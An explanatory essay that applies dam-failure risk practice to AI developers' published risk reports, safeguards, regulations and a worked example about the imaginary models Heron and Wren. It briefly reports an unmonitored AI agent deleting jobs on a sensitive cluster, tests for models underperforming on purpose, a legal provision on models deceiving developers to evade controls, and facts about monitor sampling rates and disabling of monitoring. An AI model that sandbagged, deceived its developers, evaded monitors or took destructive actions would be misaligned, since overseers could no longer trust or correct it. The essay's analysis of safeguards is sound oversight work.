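Comparisons between two plans for the same model are more reliable, because the unknown factors are the same in both. If m is steady, halving the time to notice and stop a failure halves the harm done in that time, whether there are 10 attackers or 1,000. If harmful use is growing, halving the time cuts that harm by more than half. A faster response does not reduce P, the part that nobody can take back.

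## Checking what published AI risk statements say about failure

People outside an AI company can't switch off its filters or time its staff in a drill, so they have to judge its safeguards from what it publishes: risk reports, safety frameworks (the company's own rules for dangerous models) and system cards (descriptions of a model's tests and safeguards at its release). Flood practice suggests five questions to ask about any of these documents. The table gives answers for an imaginary levee.

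| Question | Answer for a levee |
|---|---|
| What does the safeguard hold back? | A river 3 m above the land |
| Compared with what baseline? | The same flood in the same valley with no levee |
| What is it not built to stop? | Floods above the 1% level, and rain on the protected side |
| How bad, fast and reversible is failure? | 50 deaths instead of 20, deep water within an hour, weeks of pumping |
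| What happens next? | Sirens, evacuation by zone, a crew to close the gap |

A town that reported only how often its levee fails would answer none of them.

Anthropic published its second risk report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model with a system card on 3 September. Google DeepMind published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model in October.

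### What the safeguards hold back

OpenAI's statement is the plainest, and it shows roughly what a complete failure of the safeguards would expose. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

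Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates inherent risk, which a model would pose without safeguards, from residual risk, which remains with safeguards in place. To measure inherent risk, testers give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, then compare the results with Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. The April version added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

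Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies these levels to weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The weapons part includes a section on whether the model recognised tests and underperformed on purpose. A model that hid its abilities would make the harm possible if safeguards failed look smaller than it is.

Anthropic's August report covers three threats: misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, it also covers Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. Including unreleased models is useful because a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage in July. The three threats don't include criminals using Claude to break into computer networks, a risk that OpenAI and Google both track separately,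 so readers worried about that have to look in Anthropic's other documents.

### The baseline

When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are as capable as its own and have few safeguards, it says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

The reasoning is sound for a single release, and Anthropic made a similar comparison after the June bypass of Fable 5. But the reasoning can mislead when several companies use it at once. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with weak filters, and criminals do 100 points of harm with whichever model is easiest to reach. If one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to another, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. The harm would stay at 100 points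 if only one company improved its filters, but it might fall to 10 if all three did.

This is like the village below the dam, where a failure in the largest flood added no deaths but 32 people still died. Readers need to know both the harm that one company adds and the total harm. Google recognises part of the problem, acknowledging in its framework that some safeguards will protect society effectively only if every relevant developer provides similar protection.

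Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may similarly relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must announce and explain the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google routinely considers other companies' models in each decision, while OpenAI treats such a release as an exception.

Anthropic's calculation for misaligned behaviour uses the same model without safeguards as its baseline. With that baseline, it can't measure how much harm a release like Fable 5's adds, because the safeguards were the reason Fable 5 was released.

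### What the safeguards are not built to stop

Google is fairly open about the limits of its framework. The framework describes only the safeguards needed at each capability level, and Google says it can't always anticipate what more advanced models will need. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. It may also release a model's weights, and so give up control of the safeguards, if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

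For misuse, Google's framework requires filters and similar measures only before an external release, which leaves a gap for models that Google uses internally. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test at OpenAI. Google does require safeguards for high-risk internal use of models that reach its levels for automated research and misalignment, so those rules might cover a test like OpenAI's, depending on how Google classified it beforehand.

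OpenAI limits who can use GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In *Path to Astra*, a pre-launch post, OpenAI planned to give them first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The filters aren't meant to stop these people, so the protection depends on choosing them well and watching what they do. Anthropic accepts a similar risk when it exempts a life sciences company from its biological filters.

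### How bad, how fast and how reversible

Anthropic rates each threat in a word or two. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, notes that two ratings went up but none is above "low". One overall rating can cover very different dangers. A failure that would kill 100 people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year averages one death a year, and so does a failure that would kill 1,000,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The second would call for much more emergency planning, and its probability would be much harder to check.

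For misaligned behaviour, Anthropic separates severity from likelihood, and expected harm is one of the three factors it multiplies. It treats its other two threats less formally. Even for misalignment, much of the supporting evidence concerns likelihood. The sabotage chapter of the February edition begins with two claims, one based on experience with earlier models and on what training rewards, and the other on tests that found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Both claims help a reader judge whether Claude would misbehave, but not how much damage it would do.

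Google DeepMind tried to estimate severity directly for its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. It looked for ways the model could help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and estimated the harm from each, drawing on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. The company called the estimates "highly uncertain" but used them to decide which scenarios to study first. Rough estimates can be enough for this, because ranking two dangers takes less precision than measuring either one. The Gemini 4 report also has a section on how Google evaluates the severity of jailbreaks, which is closer to the harm from a particular safeguard failure.

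Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or beyond repair. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These tests are a good way to choose which dangers to prepare for, but they don't show how quickly a particular failure would spread or how much of the harm the company could undo.

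### What happens after a failure

Google's framework has "response plans", but they begin when a model becomes more capable, not when a safeguard fails. When a model reaches an alert threshold, set below a Critical Capability Level, staff assess the danger and usually apply safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the threshold instead. This is like checking whether a reservoir has outgrown its spillway, which is useful but doesn't replace an evacuation plan.

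The Gemini 4 report comes closer in a section on monitoring after launch and acting against accounts that break the rules. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has two main parts, on how much dangerous material the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack. Both relate to how often a safeguard fails. None of the chapter's headings refers to how long a failure would last.

OpenAI described monitoring for GPT-6 Astra that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. The company now sets a 30-minute limit for severe alerts, which is more informative than a promise to respond quickly because outsiders can later check whether staff met the limit.

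A system card can also go out of date soon after a launch. OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-6 Astra's card on 22 September to reflect revised alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Such an agent could do more before anyone noticed a failure than a chatbot that waits for each message, so a new product can change how severe a failure is even when the model stays the same.

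The next table brings together the answers from all three companies. Some come from older documents that the newest ones build on.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the safeguard hold back? | Three named threats, including those from a model it won't release | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" | Abilities that testers measure before counting any safeguard |
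| Compared with what baseline? | The same model without safeguards, for misaligned behaviour | Usually no safeguards, with an exception if a competitor is careless | Other public models, among other factors |
| What is it not built to stop? | Customers it exempts from filters | Advanced cyber work by approved users | Some internal misuse, and harm through other companies' models |
| How bad, fast and reversible is failure? | "Low" overall, with expected harm as a separate factor for misalignment | A fixed threshold for severe harm, and speed and reversibility as grounds for tracking a danger | Rough estimates of harm for each weapons scenario |
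| What happens next? | A new risk report every three to six months | Monitoring that can stop activity, and a 30-minute limit on severe alerts | Monitoring and account enforcement, and plans for when a model gets more capable |

The published risk statements are strongest on what the models could do without safeguards. They are weaker on what happens after a failure, where only OpenAI's includes a time limit and none includes the results of a drill.

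### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk statements, with access to nonpublic material. In March 2026 it published its review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, after reading an unredacted version (METR, 2026). Anthropic then gave METR a revised version of the report, which it also reviewed. In May METR published two versions of its review of the February risk report's section on automated research and development, and expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with the second.

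Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was judging the argument, so its review doesn't show that the risk was high.

By August, Anthropic rated this threat "low" instead of "very low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company was noticeably less confident in the rating because the models scored so well on its best tests that the results now give only a lower bound on their capability. The blogger describes the rating as staying at "low", so Anthropic had probably raised it before August.

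These two reviews and the review of the August report's misalignment section all concern what AI models might do by themselves. The most serious lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August, eleven months without biological filters for contractors, concerned weapons risk. METR's review of part of a report doesn't show that anyone outside the company has checked the rest.

thezvi was at first sceptical of regular risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming the company hadn't left out the worst.

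*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examined system cards and similar reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, up to Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. It sets the useful standard that an outsider should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, readers have to trust the company's judgement, even if the document is candid and detailed.

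Another engineer can repeat each step of a dam's incremental consequence analysis, but readers can't do the same with an AI risk report that gives only a final rating, even if the rating is right.

### Why developers say little

One of the three main reasons developers give for not saying more is that they lack the data. Google DeepMind attributed the uncertainty of its weapons estimates to a shortage of historical and empirical evidence, and its framework warns that many assessments will be partly subjective because the science is young. A lack of data is a better reason to publish a wide range, as the Bureau of Reclamation advises for dams, than to publish nothing.

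Developers also worry about helping attackers. In a pilot of its risk reports, Anthropic (2025) removed text that it thought would directly increase the risk of misuse. That risk is a strong reason to withhold how a jailbreak works or which monitoring would miss it. It is a weaker reason to withhold how long staff took to notice a failure that the company has since repaired, or how many people the failure exposed. Anthropic disclosed both for the contractor lapse.

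Anthropic also removed text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. The company decides how much benefit is enough, so it may be too quick to remove facts that embarrass it. To guard against this, it showed the removed text to METR and to an internal team assigned to challenge the report, and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. As with a dam's inundation maps, withholding information is easier to defend when someone outside the company has seen the whole document.

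### What the rules require

Laws and voluntary codes increasingly require developers to write about these risks, but they differ in whether developers must assess severity separately from likelihood.

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as flood engineers do. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine those that don't. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, to show that they comply.

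The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, in words or numbers. For example, they may use a grid that rates probability and severity separately. They must also explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin remains, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. Describing those conditions is close to stating what a safeguard isn't built to stop. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risks.

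The Code partly builds on what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's safety measures with the practices described in developers' own documents. METR (2025) wrote a template framework that any company may copy. It has sections on risk analysis, the effectiveness of safeguards, monitoring after release, and models that are at least as safe as an existing one. Comparing a model with an existing one is another way of choosing a baseline.

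California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. For likelihood, it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Developers don't have to estimate likelihood or severity, so one could comply without indicating whether a failure might kill 60 people or 6 million.

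California's legal threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than OpenAI's 2025 threshold for severe harm. A failure that killed 500 people would meet the first but not the second. Readers comparing two risk statements therefore have to check how each defines terms such as "catastrophe" and "severe harm".

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators later amended it to follow California's law more closely. For safeguard failures, the main difference between the two laws is New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

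The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and the owner of the AI developer xAI (listed as xAI in *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sums up its commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are due to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

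None of these dated commitments mentions severity or likelihood. The auditors are scheduled to start a month before the standards they could check are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set finish date. The accord could still improve risk statements if companies include the harm from failure in their standards, but it leaves that choice to them.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Severity | Likelihood | Time to report an incident |
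|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but supports binding duties | Estimate required | Estimate required | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | In force | Fixed threshold | "Foreseeable and material" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours |
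| White House accord | Voluntary, with standards due on 31 January 2027 | Up to each company | Up to each company | None among the dated commitments |

The reporting deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that took eleven months to discover a missing filter could still report it on time. They shorten the wait for regulators and other companies that might have the same flaw, but don't speed up the initial discovery.

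California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe, with an exception for cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The contractor lapse, in which Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, would probably not have qualified. A dam programme that counted only deaths would likewise miss nearly all the near-failures that American states record.

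## Writing the failure part of an AI residual-risk statement

Dam owners already map what happens when a dam fails, and a developer can describe the failure of a safeguard in a similar way. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Manual* sets minimum contents for published inundation maps, including the kind of failure, the reservoir level at the start, the assumptions about the breach and the time the front of the flood takes to arrive.

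In AI, the nearest equivalent is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an early proof of concept, presents an argument that a model cannot do something dangerous. Once a model can do it, the developer has to argue that the safeguards hold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this argument for an imaginary company. The EU Code of Practice (available at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists what a developer has to report to regulators. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and researchers have begun exploring ways to turn safeguard tests into estimates of residual risk. Together, these sources cover most parts of a failure, though none covers them all.

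### Ten times less likely, twice the harm

Suppose a company's current model, Wren, can give criminals some help with hacking and has no special safeguard against this misuse. The company estimates that Wren will contribute to one serious attack on a hospital every 20 years, and that each attack will force the hospital to turn away emergency patients for a week. An attack with that effect has a severity of 1 in this example.

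The company wants to replace Wren with Heron, a stronger model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. A filter blocks hacking requests, and the company expects it to fail badly in only one year out of 200. When it does, criminals will shut 20 hospitals for a week each, which is a severity of 20. Both models would have the same number of users.

Expected harm is 1/20 × 1 = 0.05 a year with Wren and 1/200 × 20 = 0.10 with Heron. Serious harm is ten times rarer with Heron but 20 times worse, so Heron fails the break-even rule for levees. Its filter would have to fail no more than once in 400 years to do at least as well as Wren.

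The company could still publish this:

> Heron is safer than Wren. Its filter blocked 99% of harmful requests in testing, and a serious incident is now ten times less likely. The company monitors Heron at all times and rates the remaining risk as very low.

The first sentence is wrong according to the company's own figures, but the claim that an incident is ten times less likely is true. A hospital manager could not find out that the two conflict.

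### What the filter holds back, and from whom

A better statement would begin with what a person could do with Heron if the filter were off. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) defines one danger level as a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Developers often make the mistake of describing the model with its filter on, or of naming only a subject such as "cyber risk". One test is whether the passage would need rewriting if the model were half as capable. The EU Code guards against this mistake by requiring developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability.

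The company then has to choose a baseline. Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk with no AI assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards and with a safeguarded one. They define added risk as the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Heron's company also needs a comparison with Wren, because its customers will keep using Wren if the company doesn't release Heron. A comparison with an unfiltered Heron would make the filter look impressive but wouldn't help anyone choose between Heron and Wren. Readers should distrust any percentage reduction that doesn't state its baseline.

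No filter stops everybody, so the company also has to decide which attackers it is trying to stop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers name the attackers they have in mind and state their assumptions. Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to novices with less than $30,000. Anthropic built its protections against model theft to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers out of scope. Many readers will assume a safeguard has no limit if the developer doesn't state one, so they should look for a sentence that names somebody who would get through.

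### Scenarios, likelihood and severity

Dam owners map a dry-day failure separately from a failure in a flood, and an AI developer similarly has to choose which failures to describe. Testers look for jailbreaks, but failures can also begin with staff or suppliers. A developer that lists only jailbreaks has probably not looked hard enough at its own operations. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, which gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

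Heron's company describes two failures:

| What goes wrong | Likelihood | Hospitals shut for a week | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on any request | 1 year in 250 | 15 | 0.06 |
| A wrong setting turns off the filter and its log | 1 year in 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 |
| Either | 1 year in 200 | 20 on average | 0.10 |

The less likely failure does more harm because the company would take five weeks to notice it.

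The filter's 99% score can't go in the likelihood column because it is a rate per request. Someone who tries 100 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter, if the tries are independent. A likelihood with no unit of time is a sign of this mistake. A short record without failures is also weak evidence, since a filter that fails one year in 20 has a 60% chance of going ten years without a failure.

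Clymer and colleagues show how to use safeguard tests to estimate expected damage per year. Skilled testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long they take. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and could get five a day from an unprotected model, so the work takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, spread evenly over the answers, the work takes 60 days. A novice who gives up after 30 days gets only 50 answers, which an unprotected model would have given in ten days. The developer uses the delay to estimate the average chance that an attempt succeeds, then multiplies that chance by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success.

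In this model, the safeguards change only the chance that an attack succeeds. A successful attack does the same damage with or without an AI assistant, however strong the assistant is. That may be reasonable for a known weapon, but it would miss the main problem with Heron, which is that each failure does more harm. The company would have to estimate damage separately for each AI model.

The statement also needs to give severity as a range, in a unit readers can picture, rather than as a single word such as "low". The EU Code accepts a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros.

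### From failure to repair

The contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic learned about it. Anthropic then shut off their access within 90 minutes. A developer that published only the 90 minutes would make the failure look more than 200 times shorter than it was. Time limits should run from when the safeguard fails, so readers should be wary of those that begin with "once alerted".

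The time to notice depends partly on how much the monitors check. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the cyber incidents behind one of the company's raised ratings all happened in one stream of internal traffic, where monitors checked 0.2% of requests. If monitors pick requests at random at that rate, the chance that they check at least one request from an attack is 18% for an attack of 100 requests and 86% for an attack of 1,000. They must also recognise that the request is part of an attack. In another case, an unmonitored AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computer cluster, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

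After Heron's company repaired the filter, criminals would still have the attack programs they had made, and the company expects them to shut about four more hospitals. Each hospital would reopen within a week, but some of the patients it turned away might have died. The company has to decide how much of the harm outside its own computers to describe. If every verb in the failure part describes something the company does to its own systems, such as "patch" or "restore", the description probably stops too early.

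A response plan needs a trigger, a target time and somebody with the authority to act. When a model's risk is no longer acceptable, the EU Code requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of AI safety cases, describes how safety-critical industries make a "risk owner" responsible for accepting the remaining risk or spending more to reduce it. Plans often give a target time that nobody has tested. A statement with no drill result is a sign of this.

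Clymer and colleagues give their imaginary developer a month to respond to a universal jailbreak that appears overnight. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a month was fast enough. But the novice attackers in their example need weeks or months to prepare. If Heron could shut a hospital in a day, a month would be far too slow, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't yet cover such fast threats. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, which seems optimistic once the jailbreak is public.

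### Harm that passes a working filter

About 300 security firms use Heron without the filter, because they need it to test their clients' defences. The company estimates that somebody at one of these firms will use Heron to shut a hospital once in 500 years. This adds 0.002 to the yearly harm, which is small but belongs in the total. A developer can easily leave out this kind of harm, because it happens without any safeguard failing. Readers can check whether customers exempted in one document are counted in the risk figures in another.

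The company must also decide which events would make it redo the estimate, and list them in the statement. A useful list includes at least one event that would raise the estimate and that outsiders could observe. A promise to update the statement "as needed" doesn't commit the company to anything. The EU Code requires a new report when a model gains abilities or tools, when people start using it in materially different ways, or after a serious near miss. Developers must usually report on their most capable models at least every six months.

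### A full statement for Heron

> With its filter off, Heron can break into a typical hospital's network and shut it down without a skilled person's help. Wren, the model it replaces, can help with only parts of such an attack. The company built the filter to stop criminals working alone or in small groups. A government's hackers could probably get past it or steal the model, and the estimates here leave that out. Somebody might publish a way around the filter one year in 250, shutting about 15 hospitals for a week each. Staff might turn it off by mistake one year in 1,000, shutting about 40. Each likelihood and each number of hospitals could be three times too high or too low. A serious incident is about a tenth as likely with Heron as with Wren but about 20 times worse, so on average Heron would probably do twice as much of this harm. Staff would need about a week to notice a published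 bypass and four days to repair it, or about five weeks to notice a wrong setting and one day to correct it. Even after a repair, criminals could go on using attack programs they had already made, and patients could suffer lasting harm. Staff plan to keep Heron running during repairs unless the head of security withdraws it, and they have not yet held a drill. About 300 approved security firms use Heron without the filter, and misuse by one of them might shut a hospital once in 500 years. The company will redo these estimates within six months, or sooner if Heron gains new tools, a drill takes longer than expected or a freely available model can do the same things. Hospitals should keep offline copies of their records and practise working without computers.

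The full version is more useful to both the company and the hospitals, though the company's marketing staff would prefer the short one. The full version is more useful because its readers will ask why a wrong setting would go unnoticed for five weeks and why Heron would stay online during repairs.

### What would bring the severity down

The company assumes that criminals shut one more hospital each day the filter is down, and four more in total after it is repaired. A jailbreak would last 11 days and a wrong setting 36, which gives the 15 and 40 hospitals in the statement. The next table shows the effects of several changes.

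| Change | Hospitals shut after a jailbreak | After a wrong setting | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Withdraw Heron within a day of noticing | 12 | 40 | 0.088 |
| Check every day that the filter is on | 15 | 6 | 0.066 |
| Withdraw Heron and check daily | 12 | 6 | 0.054 |
| Staged access that reaches a quarter of likely attackers | about 4 | 10 | 0.025 |
| Wren answers the requests that the filter blocks | 15 | 40 | 0.15 |

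Withdrawing the service does little by itself, because most of the delay comes before anyone notices the problem. The daily check helps more. With both changes, Heron's figure comes close to Wren's 0.05, and the estimates are too rough to show which model is then worse.

With staged access, a company releases a model to a small group first and widens the group later. This approach gives the lowest figure in the table, but only while access is limited. When the company opens Heron to everybody, the severity goes back up unless staff have used the time to hold drills and find faults. The figure also assumes that the first customers include a quarter of the likely attackers, a share that good vetting would reduce.

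Whether a fallback model reduces harm depends on when it takes over. If Wren answers the requests that Heron's filter blocks, Wren's ordinary harm of 0.05 a year returns, in addition to the harm from Heron's failures. The severity of a failure doesn't change, so a developer that reported only failures would miss the increase. Refusing those requests avoids this harm, but honest users then get no answer when the filter blocks them by mistake. It is better to keep Wren ready for when staff withdraw Heron. Customers would still have a service, so the head of security would have less reason to hesitate over the withdrawal.

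### Figures that look too exact

Nobody can know that a filter will fail one year in 250, so a critic could fairly call the number a guess. If the likelihood and severity estimates could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, Heron's expected harm could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.9 a year. Wren's 0.05 is within that range, so the full statement doesn't prove that Heron is worse.

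It does show that the company has no grounds for calling Heron safer. The words "very low" rest on the same guesses and are harder to check. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that evaluations which always assume the worst could raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The National Dam Safety Program's *Risk Communication for Dams* advises dam owners to discuss the uncertainty in their estimates. For an AI developer, this means rounding heavily, giving a range and marking which inputs come from tests and which from judgement. Some readers will still quote the middle figure without its range, whatever the wording.

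### Helping attackers

Dam agencies have faced this objection for more than twenty years. An inundation map shows residents where the water would go, but an attacker could also use it to find the dams whose failure would do the most damage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US federal agencies restricted the maps. The Army Corps of Engineers shared its maps only with emergency managers and other federal agencies, which first had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to DredgeWire's *USACE publishes policy update for inundation maps*.

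Secrecy about dam failures has harmed people downstream. Lieb (2024) reported in *9/11-era security measures and climate change put thousands at risk from dams* that Sacramento County missed the top discount on federal flood insurance because the Bureau of Reclamation's restrictions kept it from mapping a possible dam break and warning residents about it. Missing a discount can cost a homeowner about $100 a year. In Roseville, California, a consultant said that a bureau official interrupted a public meeting and told him to stop presenting the city's dam-failure maps, which FEMA had paid for. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Key National Dam Database Gets Major Upgrade* argued that restricting dam data also helped hide the failures of safety programmes, and said that no terrorist had attacked an American dam.

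The danger was real, though. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2013 intrusion into the control system of Bowman Dam in New York. The intruder could have operated a gate if workers had not already disconnected it for maintenance. The US later charged an Iranian national over the intrusion.

The Corps changed its policy in 2020 and began putting its maps online around the end of 2021. It had decided that publishing them was "more beneficial to the public than any risk of misuse". Commanders can still withhold a map when there is a significant security concern. Other agencies moved more slowly. In 2024 FERC still required people who received its maps to sign non-disclosure agreements, though dam owners could publish their own. The Bureau of Reclamation planned to start sharing more in 2025 and expected it could take more than eight years to cover all its dams.

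The Corps's decision doesn't settle the question for AI, but an AI developer could follow the example of the inundation maps, which describe what a failure would do and leave out how to cause one.

| Publish | Share only with regulators and outside reviewers |
|---|---|
| What the model could do without its filter, in general terms | The tasks and instructions that bring out the ability |
| The kinds of failure the company expects | The wording of a jailbreak that still works |
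| Roughly how long staff would take to notice | Which traffic the monitors skip, and how to turn them off |
| The length and harm of a failure after its repair | Details of a flaw that other companies may still have |

Anthropic left simple ways of disabling its monitoring out of its public report but told readers that they existed. It also listed ten controls against model theft and withheld its caveats on six, without showing which six. The EU Code also limits what is published. The regulator receives the full report except for anything national security law protects, while any public summary leaves out details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

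The hardest item to decide whether to publish is how long a failure takes to notice. If criminals knew that Heron's staff need a week, they would know how long they have. Roseville solved a similar problem with a map that shows the combined flood zones of several dams without identifying which dam threatens which house. A developer with several models could likewise publish the longest delay for any of them without naming the model. It could also shorten the worst delays before publishing the old figures, which is easier with software than with a dam.

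Hiding what a model can do protects less than hiding a dam's weak points, because attackers can often learn a model's abilities by using it. Hiding them would mostly keep hospitals from learning about them.

### Alarming people

The Congressional Research Service points out that a map can also frighten people who misread it. The National Dam Safety Program suggests comparing the risk with other risks, describing the benefits as well as the dangers, and focusing on what people can do. For Heron, the company could compare its 0.10 with the number of hospitals that criminals already shut each year without AI, and describe the security flaws that the approved firms have fixed with Heron's help.

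Some alarm would be reasonable, because it leads people to prepare. Lieb describes Bucoda, a town in Washington State ten miles below a dam. The fire chief there expects 20 feet of water within a couple of hours if the dam fails, and flood insurance costs so much that homeowners often go without it. Residents who know about the dam can plan a way out.

The people who most need the full statement can act on it, such as hospital managers, regulators and the companies that build products on Heron. Somebody who lives near a hospital can do very little about the model, so a public version could be shorter, provided it keeps the sentence saying that failures are rarer but worse.

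### Creating liability

A company's lawyers may object that a plaintiff could use the statement in court. If Heron did shut 20 hospitals, the statement would show that the company had expected this.

Saying nothing would not remove that evidence, because developers already write much of it down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which calls for an internal Safeguards Report covering each way a model could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The EU Code calls for developers to keep records of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years, and a court might order a company to hand over such documents. The short statement also carries a legal risk, because customers could argue that "safer than Wren" misled them.

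Careful wording reduces the exposure. Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that it expects to keep meeting its standard for known chemical and biological weapons, but can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. Heron's company could likewise present its figures as estimates made on a stated date, not promises.

The objection still has some force, because a company that publishes a full statement while its competitors publish "very low" gives plaintiffs more to quote and might also lose customers. A rule requiring the same statement from every developer would remove most of that disadvantage. Until there is one, the companies with the worst failures to describe have the strongest reason to leave them out.
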